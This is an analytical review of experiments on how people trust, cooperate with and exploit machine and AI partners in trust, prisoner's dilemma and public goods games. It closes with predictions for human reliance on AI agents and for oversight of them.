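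According to the paper's abstract, participants kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats only about half the time. However, the underlying figures combine participants' statements with the AI's. In the treatment where the researchers could check threats, participants made only about 14 of the 558, so most of the threats that weren't carried out were the AI's. Perhaps participants who had just defected used the next chat to promise better behaviour.

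### Fair, cooperative and selfish agents

In 2024, Wang, Song and colleagues had 1,152 students in China play ten one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, each with a new partner, so the students had no strategic reason to cooperate (*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, 2026). The two players sent each other two messages before choosing. Each earned 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 80 and the cooperator earned 10.

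All the machine partners ran on GPT-4. Cooperative agents were told to care about both players' payoffs, and selfish agents only about their own. Fair agents were told to value fairness but put their own interests somewhat ahead of their partner's. Half of the participants knew whether they were playing with humans or "intelligent machines", and the other half knew only that their partners could be either. The main results were the same in both groups.

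Participants who knew what their partners were cooperated about as much with fair agents as with humans. They cooperated about half a standard deviation less with cooperative agents, and less still with selfish ones. With 144 participants in each group, the data do not rule out a difference of up to a third of a standard deviation between fair agents and humans.

People probably stopped cooperating with the selfish agents because these agents often broke their promises. Their response to the cooperative agents is harder to explain, since those agents always kept their word and participants rated them as more trustworthy, likeable and fair than human partners. But when participants guessed how often others in their group had cooperated, some expected others to return the agents' kindness and some expected them to exploit it. Participants with fair agents expected much more cooperation from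 each other. All participants guessed after playing, so some may have assumed that others had behaved as they did.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. Fair agents behaved roughly this way. People may see such a partner as an equal who is owed fair treatment, and see one that always cooperates as an easy source of points.

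Participants never met the same partner twice, and defecting earned 10 points more even against a cooperator, so fear of retaliation should not have mattered. But some participants may have doubted that the ten "intelligent machines" were separate partners. If they thought a single program controlled them all, they would have seen an occasional defection by a fair agent as a warning.

Wang and colleagues also report that people cooperated most with agents that occasionally broke promises. The analysis pools all three kinds of agent, so it largely repeats the comparison between them. The agents also differed in what they wrote, so the result does not show that an agent would gain cooperation by breaking more promises.

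Participants cooperated with fair agents and humans at similar rates, so these agents "overcame" the machine penalty in overall cooperation. But participants reached agreements to cooperate more often with fair agents than with humans, and kept those agreements less reliably. The extra agreements seem to have made up for the extra broken promises.

### Conversation or predictability

All three kinds of agent in Wang and colleagues' experiment wrote fluent messages and often secured agreements, but only the fair ones matched humans, so being able to talk is not enough to remove the penalty.

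Anwar and Georgalos think one chat was enough in their experiment because the AI was predictable, though the silent AI was predictable too. It opened at least 98% of games by cooperating and almost always retaliated against defection, yet participants cooperated only half the time. They had to discover its strategy by playing, whereas people who could chat learned it before their first choice. With the silent AI, both players cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three.

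Predictability can also put a machine partner at a disadvantage, because people in a one-shot game can safely exploit a partner that is certain to cooperate, as the cooperative agents were. Many language models seem to be similarly predictable. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people cooperated in 56% of rounds with a fixed partner but only 29% when their partners kept changing. Most of the models cooperated at high rates in both cases, and one, Qwen, cooperated in every round.

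Without conversation, a smaller gap in cooperation appeared even in long games. In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play 50 rounds with each of three partners, labelled as a human, a rule-based AI and a language model. GPT-4 Turbo made all three partners' choices. Participants cooperated 54% of the time with the supposed human and about 48% with each supposed machine. The experiment forbade all communication, so it doesn't show whether talking would have closed the gap.

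Some evidence suggests that talk does more than convey a strategy. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 experiment by Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov in which communication raised cooperation with language models even in one-shot games. A selfish player in such a game has no use for information about the partner, so people may have felt somewhat bound by what they had said. Anwar and Georgalos also cite a 2023 study by Bogliacino and colleagues, in which people believed individual promises less when AI generated them, although overall trust was similar to that with human communication.

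People seem to feel some commitment to a machine after talking to it, but less than they feel to a person. This weaker commitment matters less in repeated games, because the machine can explain why cooperating will earn them more. A short written description of its strategy might work just as well as a conversation, but none of these experiments compared the two. Conversation would have had more trouble swaying the American trustees, who played only once and already knew that the AI had trusted them. It could have changed their choice only by making them feel that they owed the AI something.

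## Machines as members of a group

Taking advantage of a machine in a two-player game harms only the machine or its owner. In a group that also includes other people, anyone who gives less because of the machine gives less to those people too. The machine penalty might therefore be smaller in groups, unless people use the machine's presence as an excuse to give less to everyone.

In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners assumed to be machines*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025) had 1,988 Americans play a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens a round, worth 10 cents, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.6 before sharing them equally. Contributing a token therefore cost a player 0.6 tokens and gave each of the other three players 0.4.

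All the players were people, but in some groups everyone read that their three partners were "computer programs that make decisions". This deception ruled out any effect of programs playing differently from people.

| What players saw and could do after each round | How much less they contributed with supposed machines (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Saw only the group's total | 2.4 to 4.0 tokens |
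| Saw each player's contribution | 1.5 to 5.8 tokens |
| Saw contributions and could reward players | 2.2 to 5.9 tokens |
| Saw contributions and could punish players | 1.0 to 4.2 tokens |
| Saw contributions and could do either | −1.5 to 2.3 tokens |

The penalty in the first row is about 3 tokens, or 16% of what each player could spend. It probably overstates any one person's reluctance to cooperate with machines. All four members of these groups falsely believed they were playing with machines, so each was responding to people who might also be holding back. A small initial reluctance could have grown as players responded to each other's low contributions.

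### Rewards and punishments

Players paid 4 tokens to give another player 12 as a reward or take away 12 as a punishment, as in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (Rand, Dreber and colleagues, 2009), an experiment with only human players. Rewards and punishments each raised contributions, but neither alone closed the gap between players with supposed machines and players with supposed humans. When both were available, players with supposed machines contributed 1.8 tokens more than when they had only one of the two (p = 0.025). Players with supposed humans contributed 1 token less, which could be due to chance. If that drop was real, over a third of the narrowing of the gap came from people cooperating less with humans.

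Makovi and colleagues conclude that combining rewards and punishment eliminates the penalty, but a gap of 2 tokens would still fit their data. The intervals in the table imply that the gap was smaller with both than with rewards alone (p of about 0.007). It is less certain that the gap was smaller with both than with punishment alone (p of about 0.08).

Players also still rewarded supposed machines less often than supposed humans. When rewards were the only tool, players used 73% of their opportunities to reward supposed humans and 47% of those to reward supposed machines. With both tools, the rates were 46% and 31%.

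These rewards affected earnings more than the contributions did. If everyone rewards everyone, each player pays 12 tokens and receives 36, a profit of 24 per round, compared with a gain of only 12 if everyone contributes everything. At the rates observed when players had both tools, rewards earned them about 11 tokens a round among supposed humans and 7.4 among supposed machines. Players in the "machine" groups therefore earned less, even though they contributed about as much.

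Average bonuses were also lower when participants could both punish and reward ($3.83) than when they could only reward ($4.21). Other prices for rewards and punishments might have produced a different result. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), which sampled 360 versions of the game with 7,100 participants, reports that punishment consistently raised contributions but that its effects on payoffs varied widely.

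### Why the combination might work

Players used only 2% to 4% of their opportunities to punish, whatever they believed about their partners, so the punishments themselves are unlikely to explain why the gap closed. Makovi and colleagues looked instead at what players did after receiving rewards.

When only rewards were available, players who had just received two or three rewards from supposed humans kept their contributions steady, while those who had received as many from supposed machines cut theirs, as if testing whether the machines would keep rewarding them for less. This difference disappeared when punishment was also possible. The researchers suggest that rewards gave players a reason to contribute, while the threat of punishment discouraged them from testing the machines.

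This explanation would fit the algorithm exploitation that Karpus and colleagues found in pairs, since a partner that can reward but not punish is safer to take advantage of. But the researchers arrived at it after seeing the data and call it exploratory. Their supporting test (p = 0.022) used only the cases where they had already noticed the pattern, so the p-value overstates the evidence. Players who received many rewards may also have differed in other ways. A better test would use programmed partners that reward everyone on the same schedule and vary only whether players think those partners can punish them.

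### Trusting people who help machines

People in a group also judge how others treat its members. Makovi, Sargsyan and colleagues (2023), in *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms*, studied this in five experiments with 7,917 participants. The game had four roles:

1. A helper decides whether to split their money equally with a beneficiary, who has none.
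2. A punisher sees the choice. If the helper kept everything, the punisher can give up a quarter of their own money to destroy half of the helper's.
3. A trustor learns what either the helper or the punisher did, and decides how much money to send that player. The researchers triple it, and the player chooses how much to return.

The main experiment had 3,761 participants and used no deception. Bots could take any role except trustor. The table shows how people treated human helpers and punishers, depending on whether the beneficiary was a person or a bot.

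| | Human beneficiary | Bot beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpers who shared | 86% | 59% |
| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who had shared | 68% | 63% |
| Share of their money that trustors sent to a helper who had not | 14% | 27% |
| Punishers who punished a helper for not sharing | 48% | 27% |
| Extra trust a punisher earned by punishing | 21 points | 5 points |

Trustors trusted helpers who shared with a bot nearly as much as those who shared with a person. The main difference was that trustors were more forgiving of helpers who gave a bot nothing. *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks* reports similar leniency in a game where players could see how others had behaved. Participants gave to 22% of people who had refused to help a bot, compared with 16% of those who had refused to help a human.

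People were much less lenient when a bot refused to share. Punishers punished 42% of bots and 48% of humans that kept everything from a person, a difference that could be due to chance. They also earned about as much trust by punishing a bot (19 points) as by punishing a human (21 points). People therefore seem willing to enforce a norm of sharing against machines, but less willing to enforce it when a person refuses to share with a machine.

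It is less obvious why 59% of helpers shared with a bot at all. Participants in a separate experiment said that bots didn't want money, though they thought bots acted as if they did. Makovi and colleagues argue that helpers shared partly to show trustors that they could be trusted. Generosity towards the experimenter, a possibility March had raised, seems to have mattered little. Only one of the 3,833 written explanations the researchers analysed mentioned the experimenters' welfare.

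### What people think others believe

Makovi and colleagues attribute part of the difference in trust to uncertainty about whether others think people *should* share with bots. In their third experiment, participants guessed how many others thought helpers should share, then said how much they would hypothetically trust helpers who shared and helpers who didn't. Participants whose guess was 10 percentage points higher gave helpers about 2.6 points more trust for sharing.

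Sharing raised trust in a helper by 54 points when the beneficiary was human and by 36 when it was a bot. The relationship between perceived agreement and trust is too weak to explain most of this 18-point gap. Even if perceived agreement directly caused trust, it would have to be about 70 points lower for bots than for humans to produce the whole gap.

In two further experiments, trustors were told that most people supported sharing. In the first, this message increased the trust bots earned by sharing with people, from 44 to 55 points, but had no clear effect on the trust people earned by sharing with bots. In the second, only the trust people earned by sharing with bots clearly increased, from 37 to 46 points.

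The researchers excluded participants who disbelieved the message. This is a particular problem in the second experiment, which compared believers with everyone who had received no message. People who believe a message saying that most others favour sharing may already be more inclined to reward sharing. When the researchers included the disbelievers, the results were similar but no longer statistically significant. The message may help, but these experiments don't establish how much.

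### One AI among three people

Mutzner and colleagues had 236 participants play ten rounds in groups of three people and one bot, which the researchers labelled either human or AI. Each player received 100 tokens a round, and the researchers multiplied contributions by 1.5 and shared them among all four players. Players saw the group's total but not who had contributed what.

Contributions were similar whether or not the bot carried the AI label, starting at about 40 to 50 tokens and falling to about 30 to 40. The researchers had predicted that people would cooperate less with a bot labeled as AI. Participants contributed more after rounds in which the others had contributed more.

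The bot always contributed everything, always contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average. None of these strategies had a clear effect here, although Yasseri and colleagues describe a simulation in which agents that mimicked other players made cooperation easier to achieve. If people barely responded to whether the fourth player gave 100 tokens or none, it is less surprising that they didn't respond to its label.

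### Testing whether two groups are the same

In *Stingy bots can improve human welfare in experimental sharing networks*, labelling the bots made no statistically significant difference to a group's wealth, but the effect may still have been large. In sessions with bots that reciprocated, average wealth was 228 units when the bots were hidden and 248 when they were labelled. The standard errors imply that the effect of labelling could have been anywhere from a decrease of about 10% to an increase of about 27%.

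Researchers use an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out any difference large enough to matter. They first choose the smallest difference they would care about, which Mutzner and colleagues set at 5 tokens. They then run two one-sided tests, one to check whether the data rule out people contributing at least 5 tokens less with an AI, and the other at least 5 tokens more.

The estimated difference was 0.40 tokens less with the AI, with a standard error of 2.03. The two test statistics are

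(−0.40 + 5) / 2.03 = 2.27 and (−0.40 − 5) / 2.03 = −2.66.

The test rejects a difference of 5 tokens or more in either direction (p = 0.012 for less with the AI and p = 0.004 for more). Equivalently, the 90% confidence interval, which runs from 3.75 tokens less with the AI to 2.95 more, lies entirely within the 5-token limits.

The researchers had not preregistered this test, so they could have chosen the 5-token limit after seeing the results. The same data would have passed with a limit of 4 tokens but failed with 3. Five tokens is about an eighth of a typical contribution, which is small but not negligible.

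A bigger problem is what the estimate measures. It comes from a model that holds constant what the participant and the others contributed in the previous round. If the AI label made someone give less in round two and they gave less again in round three out of habit, the model would count only part of the second drop as an effect of the label. About 28% of a change in someone's contribution carried over to their next one. A constant effect of d tokens per round would therefore build up to roughly

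d / (1 − 0.28) = 1.4d.

At the lower end of the interval, a drop of 3.75 tokens would become about 5.2, just outside the limit. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the model treats the three people in each group as independent although they influenced one another.

After the experiment, 18.6% of participants said they had at some point doubted the description of their group, which would tend to hide any effect of the label. Excluding them raised the advantage of the human label in the main regression from 1.1 tokens to 3.1, though either figure could be due to chance. The experiment makes a large penalty unlikely, but its evidence against a modest one is weaker than the equivalence test suggests.

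The groups that could both reward and punish would fail the same equivalence test. Its margin is 5 per cent of 20 tokens, or 1 token, and the interval for those groups extends to a penalty of 2.3 tokens. Combining reward and punishment may therefore have reduced the penalty without removing it.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Mutzner and colleagues suggest that the label made no difference because players couldn't see individual contributions. This can't be the whole explanation, since Makovi and colleagues found a clear penalty when players saw only the total, and a similar one when they saw each contribution. But they varied visibility only in groups where every partner was a supposed machine, so seeing individual contributions couldn't help a player single one out. None of these experiments varied visibility in a public goods game with both human and machine partners.

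The number of machines is a more promising explanation. Makovi and colleagues also told some players that only one or two of their three partners were machines, and contributions in these groups were no different from those in supposedly all-human groups. This agrees with the results for one AI among three people. However, the researchers included these groups only as an exploratory test and report the one-machine and two-machine groups together, so there could still be a penalty with two machines that the average doesn't show.

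Caring about other people's earnings would explain some of this pattern but not all of it. Suppose a player values another person's token at w of their own and doesn't care what machines earn. With n human partners, contributing a token costs 0.6 and provides a benefit worth 0.4nw, so the player contributes if

0.4nw > 0.6, which means w > 1.5/n.

To contribute, a player must put a weight above 0.5 on each human partner's money, relative to their own, when there are three human partners, and above 0.75 when there are two. With only one, the weight must be above 1.5, so the player would need to value that person's money more than their own. With none, no weight is high enough. Contributions should therefore fall with each added machine. If contributions really stay level until the last human partner is gone, people may instead be following a norm that they apply whenever another person is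 present.

In a collective-risk dilemma, group members must contribute enough to reach a shared target or risk losing the money they have kept. According to *The art of compensation*, groups with three artificial agents among six members succeeded no more often than all-human groups, even though the agents used strategies that had succeeded before. The humans' average payoff was higher in the mixed groups, possibly because they left more of the contributing to the agents. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that most participants wrongly thought the agents contributed less than people did. Because the agents played differently from the humans they replaced, comparing mixed groups with all-human ones can't isolate the effect of knowing that machines were present.

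Sanctions cannot explain why the penalty was absent with one AI, because players in that experiment had no way to reward or punish anyone. In public goods games, researchers have tested whether sanctions reduce the penalty only when all of a player's partners were supposed machines. Sanctions could matter differently in mixed groups, because a player who sees individual contributions can reward or punish one member but can't withhold a contribution from the machine alone. Since people rewarded supposed machines less often even when they contributed about as much, a mixed group could show no penalty in its contributions and still show one in its rewards.

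## Stated trust in AI compared with choices in the games

According to *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026), researchers still study trust in AI mainly with questionnaires rather than games, even though people may report distrusting AI while still relying on it.

Survey answers can differ from choices in the games for three reasons. Survey questions are usually about AI in general, while a player faces one particular partner. A respondent loses nothing by answering carelessly, while a player can lose money. And surveys cover whether people trust machines, but not how they treat a machine that has trusted them.

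### AI in general and one particular partner

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. They found that 46% said they were willing to trust AI systems, while 66% said they used AI regularly. These answers are compatible, because "AI systems" could mean anything from a spam filter to a program that diagnoses cancer, and people can use a chatbot every day while checking what it tells them.

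Someone who says they don't trust AI may still have good reason to trust it in a game. In Karpus and colleagues' trust game, a trustor could expect to gain by trusting if the chance of repayment was above 43%. A person who thinks an AI will repay half the time should therefore trust it there, but might want much better odds before saying in a survey that they trust AI.

Stated trust in AI may also measure something different from trust in the games. When people judge AI, they mainly consider its ability and reliability, and pay less attention to honesty or goodwill. In a trust game, ability hardly matters because any program can return half the money, but the trustor has to guess whether the trustee will do so.

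Economists met a similar problem in research on trust between people. A standard survey question asks whether "most people can be trusted" or "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues compared Harvard students' answers to such questions with their choices in trust games. The answers predicted poorly how much students trusted a partner, but did predict how trustworthy the students were. Questions about past behaviour, such as lending things to friends, predicted trust better.

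Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2003) found the opposite in a large German sample, where survey answers predicted sending money but not returning it. Evans and Revelle (2008) also found that people with higher trust scores invested more, as Oksanen, Savela and colleagues (2020) note in *Trust Toward Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales (2013) offered a way to reconcile these results, arguing that sending money depends on expectations and on preferences, such as generosity or a dislike of risk, while the standard question mostly measures expectations.

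If that is right, a general question about trust in AI should capture even less of what drives choices in the games. Replacing a person with a machine can change a trustor's preferences without changing how they expect their partner to behave, since they may feel less generous towards a machine and less afraid of betrayal.

People's answers can look more favourable when they are asked about a partner they have just played with. After a public goods game, Mutzner and colleagues asked participants about trust, fairness and cohesion in their group. Average answers did not differ significantly between groups with a supposed AI and groups with only supposed humans. Participants described the AI as trustworthy and fair, but as more of a tool than a teammate. They were slightly less likely to say they had done what they thought the rest of the group expected.

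### Trusting a machine and treating it well

Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, collected 162 studies that compared a machine partner with a human one, and could combine the results of 146. They included a study only if both partners did the task equally well. The machines included robots, virtual characters and chatbots.

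Some of these studies measured dollars and others measured ratings, so Zhou and colleagues converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' g:

g = J × (average with a machine − average with a human) / s

Here s is the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within each group differ. J corrects for the slight exaggeration of the difference between groups in small samples, and is roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N participants. If 20 people send a machine $5 on average, another 20 send a human $6, and s is $3.30, then J is 0.98 and g is about −0.30. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

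| What the studies measured | Studies | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust, such as taking a risk on the partner | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Stated trust, such as rating the partner's reliability | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | 13 | −0.09 | −0.18 to 0.01 |
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing in a dictator game | 9 | −0.65 | −0.82 to −0.48 |
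| Moral engagement, such as acting morally or feeling guilt | 8 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.27 |

On average, people trusted machine partners about as much as human partners but treated them considerably worse. If individual results follow a bell curve, an effect size of g = −0.65 means that the average person with a machine partner behaved less generously than about 74% of people with a human partner. For behavioural trust, the equivalent figure is 51%.

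The estimate for behavioural trust is fairly precise. With a standard deviation of $3.30, about the middle of the range in Schniter and colleagues' robot experiment, the interval would run from about 53 cents less for the machine than for a person to 40 cents more. But the estimate is an average across many different situations. Results varied between studies by more than chance would explain, so people may trust a particular machine noticeably more or less than a person.

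Stated trust was slightly lower for machines, but this is only weak evidence that people trust machines more in practice than they admit. The estimates for stated and behavioural trust differ by 0.09, which could easily be due to chance given their standard errors. The difference between behavioural trust and prosocial behaviour is 0.63, far too large to be plausibly due to chance.

How researchers word a question may matter more than whether they ask one or observe a choice. Participants rated machines as less competent (g = −0.46) and less likeable (g = −0.35) than humans, even though both partners performed equally well. The gap in competence ratings was much bigger than the gap in stated trust.

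Only nine studies measured prosocial behaviour, and only eight measured moral engagement. Results within each group varied no more than chance could explain, so Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the gaps depend on the kind of machine or the setting. With so few studies, though, real variation could easily be missed. Also, even when the human and machine partners perform equally well, there may be nobody who receives the machine's earnings. If only a third of the gap in prosocial behaviour were due to the partner being a machine, as in the sharing choices that von Schenk and colleagues studied, g would be about −0.2 instead of −0.65.

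The small average difference in strategic choices is compatible with algorithm exploitation, because this category mixes games and roles in which people behave very differently. Counting each choice as 0 or 1, g is about −0.9 for Karpus and colleagues' American trustees, about −0.27 for their prisoner's dilemma, and about −0.06 for Bazazi and colleagues' British prisoner's dilemma. An average across such games can be close to zero even if people often exploit machines that have already trusted them.

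The studies appeared between 2003 and 2024, and most of the machines followed fixed rules, used older forms of machine learning or were secretly operated by a person. Zhou and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the review that none of the generative AI studies they had found met their criteria. They describe their results as a benchmark for the period before generative AI. The 12-point drop in trust when ChatGPT decided for the trustee corresponds to a g of about −0.26, a larger drop than the average for the older machines could plausibly be.

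### An imaginary $1,000

Researchers can ask about a particular partner without putting real money at stake. In 2019, Oksanen and colleagues asked 1,077 Americans to imagine that they were the trustor in a trust game and had $1,000 they could send to an opponent, with the amount sent being tripled as usual. The instructions named the opponent either "Michael" or "jdrx894" and described it as a robot, described it as an artificial intelligence or gave no description. All participants earned $0.90 regardless of their choice, and no opponent made a decision.

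| Description of the opponent | Average given to "Michael" | Average given to "jdrx894" |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | $460 | $540 |
| Artificial intelligence | $455 | $493 |
| No description | $416 | $489 |

The opponent's description made no significant difference (p = 0.12). Opponents described as robots received about $44 more than those with no description, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to $89. The name mattered more, with participants giving "jdrx894" about $63 more than "Michael" (p = 0.001), although Oksanen and colleagues had predicted that people would trust a human name more.

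These results resemble those of paid games in two respects. Participants gave away 48% of their imaginary money, close to the half that trustors typically send when the money is real, and they were no less willing to trust a machine than a person, as in Schniter and colleagues' paid experiment. Oksanen and colleagues recommend the trust game because it measures actual behaviour, but participants in their version only stated what they would do.

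The answers are hard to interpret because no real money was at stake. Giving away $500 cost participants nothing, so they could easily seem generous or adventurous. Half of them finished the task in 44 seconds or less, and Oksanen and colleagues did not check whether participants had understood how to earn the most. Someone who chose $500 because it was the midpoint of the scale can't be distinguished from someone who chose it after weighing the risk. If many participants chose the midpoint without weighing the risk, it would also be harder to detect any real difference in how they treated humans and machines.

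The comparison has another weakness. The instructions never called the undescribed opponents human, because the researchers did not want to hint that other opponents might not be. A participant could easily have taken an opponent named "jdrx894" for a bot. The experiment therefore compares opponents described as machines with opponents that some participants may also have thought were machines.

Imaginary money would probably be more misleading if participants were deciding whether to repay a machine. In Karpus and colleagues' experiment, repaying an AI meant giving up 60 cents, and most American trustees refused. With imaginary money, participants can make a good impression by saying they would repay, without losing any money. Oksanen and colleagues asked only about giving money to an opponent, so their results can't show whether people would exploit a machine that had trusted them.

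Other evidence suggests that people judge machines more harshly when they only imagine interacting with them. In the studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, participants who imagined an interaction rated machines well below humans on qualities like empathy and attention to customers' needs (g = −0.71). Participants who interacted in real time rated machines and humans about the same (g = 0.08). Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from consumer research and found a modest average aversion to AI (d = −0.21, on nearly the same scale as g). The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and close to zero in the most recent years.

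A realistic study does not necessarily pay people for their choices, and participants also did different things in the imagined and real interactions. A direct test would give everyone the same trust game with the same partner labels, but pay only half the participants according to their decisions. Testing both roles would show whether real money affects trust or repayment more.

### Preferring AI and choosing it

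People sometimes prefer AI to humans. Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. As they had proposed, people moderately preferred AI (d = 0.27) when they thought it was more capable than a human and didn't think the task required attention to their personal circumstances. Otherwise they preferred humans (d = −0.50).

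MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) reports that people favour AI for tasks such as detecting fraud and sorting large datasets, but are more reluctant to accept it in therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. Patients, for example, may resist even an accurate system because they think it will overlook what is unusual about them.

Even when both conditions hold, people would be expected to prefer humans slightly in some situations. After removing eight outliers, the researchers predicted that 80% of comparable studies would find an effect between −0.14 and 0.67, where negative values mean a preference for humans.

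The preference for AI was stronger when studies measured attitudes than when they measured behaviour. This is the opposite of the idea that people say they distrust AI but rely on it anyway. Jiang's (2025) doctoral thesis on marketing and customer service, *How Do Machines Win and How Do Humans Matter?*, does support that idea. It combined 170 studies and found that using AI reliably improved behavioural outcomes but affected attitudes less consistently.

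These reviews may disagree because they cover different kinds of behaviour, such as following advice, buying a product or choosing a human over a machine, and people have different reasons for each. Surveys therefore don't consistently make people seem more trusting of AI than they are, or less.

The reviews also contain little direct evidence about the games. According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, the articles Qin and colleagues used date from 2022 or earlier, and none of their titles mentions an economic game. Many concern medical advice, hiring or customer service, where people decide whether a machine is good enough to help them. A trustee in a game decides whether a machine deserves repayment, and could admire an AI's abilities but still take the 100 points.

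Qin and colleagues also found that people favoured AI more in studies where each participant judged only a human or only an AI than in studies where each judged both. This fits the suggestion that trust in the trust games fell with ChatGPT but not with robots partly because participants in the ChatGPT experiment decided about both partners at once. However, the studies that Qin and colleagues compared also differed in other ways.

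Chugunova and Sele (2022) reviewed 138 experiments from several disciplines in *We and It*. They concluded that people generally behave more rationally with machines and respond to them less emotionally and socially. People also seemed willing to accept a machine's support, sometimes too readily, but reluctant to give up their authority to decide. Someone can therefore rely on a machine's advice but be unwilling to let it act alone, and a single question about trust would not distinguish the two. Yasseri and colleagues, citing this review and March's, conclude that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation.

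### Attitudes and paid choices in the same people

To find out whether the people who say they trust AI also act on that trust, researchers have to measure attitudes and behaviour in the same people, because comparing the averages can't show this. Few have done so with machine partners in paid games.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment with 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o for at least four minutes, knowing that it was an AI. They then answered questions about it and played a paid trust game in which they could entrust it with up to 100 points.

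Some versions of the chatbot were made more humanlike with a name, an informal style, varied response times and a warmer manner. Participants rated the most humanlike version 0.39 points higher for human-likeness on a five-point scale and exchanged more messages with it. But they entrusted almost exactly as many points to it as to the least humanlike version (d = 0.002), and the data ruled out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations or more. Stated trust did not rise overall either.

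In some countries, however, stated trust did change, rising in Brazil with the more humanlike design and falling in Japan with one version of it. These results are exploratory and come from about 100 people per version in each country, so they need replication.

The experiment shows that making a chatbot seem more human does not necessarily lead people to report more trust in it or to trust it with more money. The two measures could still be related, since the design could leave both averages unchanged even if the people who reported more trust also sent more points.

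Mutzner and colleagues related individual attitudes to paid choices. Among participants who played with a supposed AI, those who reported more trust contributed more to the group (regression coefficient 7.3, p = 0.006, on contributions of up to 100 tokens). But those who were generally more accepting of AI contributed less than others with similar answers to the remaining questions (coefficient −5.8, p = 0.001).

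This could mean that people who welcome AI are happy to let it contribute in their place. It could also be an artifact of the regression, because trust and acceptance probably overlap, and when a regression includes two overlapping attitudes, each coefficient describes only what is left after accounting for the other. Participants also answered the questions after playing, so those in generous groups may have reported more trust because the game had gone well.

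Oksanen and colleagues found that people's confidence in using robots weakly predicted how much they gave to a robot or AI in an unpaid game. Participants rated their confidence on statements such as "I'm confident in my ability to learn how to use robots". Confidence was the best predictor measured, with a standardised coefficient of 0.16, or about $52 more for each standard deviation of confidence. All the measured characteristics together explained only 9% of the variation in giving. The researchers did not run the same analysis for opponents with no description, so confident people may have given more to everyone.

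In any study with only machine partners, generous people and people who like risk will tend to send more, whatever they think of AI. To isolate the effect of attitudes to AI, researchers need to compare how the same person treats a human and a machine. Dvorak and colleagues did this and found that people who considered AI trustworthy reduced their cooperation with ChatGPT less.

Weak correlations don't prove that attitudes are unimportant, because one survey answer and one choice are both noisy measures. If the noise in each is unrelated, then

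observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the answer × reliability of the choice).

Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people. If reliability is 0.6 for the answer to a question about trust in AI and 0.5 for a choice in a game, a true correlation of 0.4 between them would appear as about 0.22. An experimenter would need around 160 participants for an 80% chance of detecting it. Asking several questions and observing several choices would give a more accurate estimate of the correlation.

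A better study would measure people's attitudes some time before the games, then have the same people play for money as both trustor and trustee, with human and machine partners. If stated trust mainly reflects expectations, it should predict how much people send to a machine but not how much they return to it, because someone who expects an AI to behave well may rely on it more without being any less willing to take advantage of it.

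## What the games predict for reliance on AI agents and oversight of them

The experiments suggest different predictions for people who use, deal with, or supervise AI agents. Someone who asks an agent to book a flight is much like a trustor, because they hand over something valuable before they know what the agent will do with it. Someone who deals with another person's agent is more like a trustee, at least when the agent has already taken a risk on them. A supervisor who can correct or stop an agent is like a player who can punish others in a group game.

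| Role in the game | Similar situation | Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustor | A person assigns a task to an agent | People assign the task to an AI about as often as to a human assistant with the same record | A clear difference in either direction when the records match |
| Trustee | A buyer receives goods from a seller's agent before paying | Buyers fail to pay more often if the agent is an AI, but less so if they know which person would lose the money | Equal payment rates for AI and human agents |
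| Player who can punish | A supervisor sees a mistake and can correct it at a cost | Supervisors correct an AI's visible mistakes about as often as an employee's | Clearly more or fewer corrections of the same mistake at the same cost |

The prediction about buyers has the strongest evidence, at least in the United States, where trustees repaid an AI less than half as often as they repaid a human. The prediction about assigning tasks is less secure, because people trusted ChatGPT less than a person when it decided for somebody else. The prediction about supervisors is the weakest. Players in the group games could see what each member had contributed and only had to decide whether to pay to punish that member, but a supervisor usually has to spend time or money to find out whether anything went wrong.

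### When checking pays

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. Each payment is faulty with probability p, a fault costs the company L dollars, and checking a payment costs c dollars and catches any fault. Without a check, the company loses pL on average, so checking pays if

pL > c, which means p > c/L.

If p is 2%, L is $1,000 and c is $15, the expected loss on an unchecked payment is $20, so checking saves $5 per payment. Checking is worthwhile only if p is above 1.5%. A supervisor who believes that p is 1% expects to lose only $10 per payment, so they stop checking. If the true rate is still 2%, not checking costs the company $5 per payment on average.

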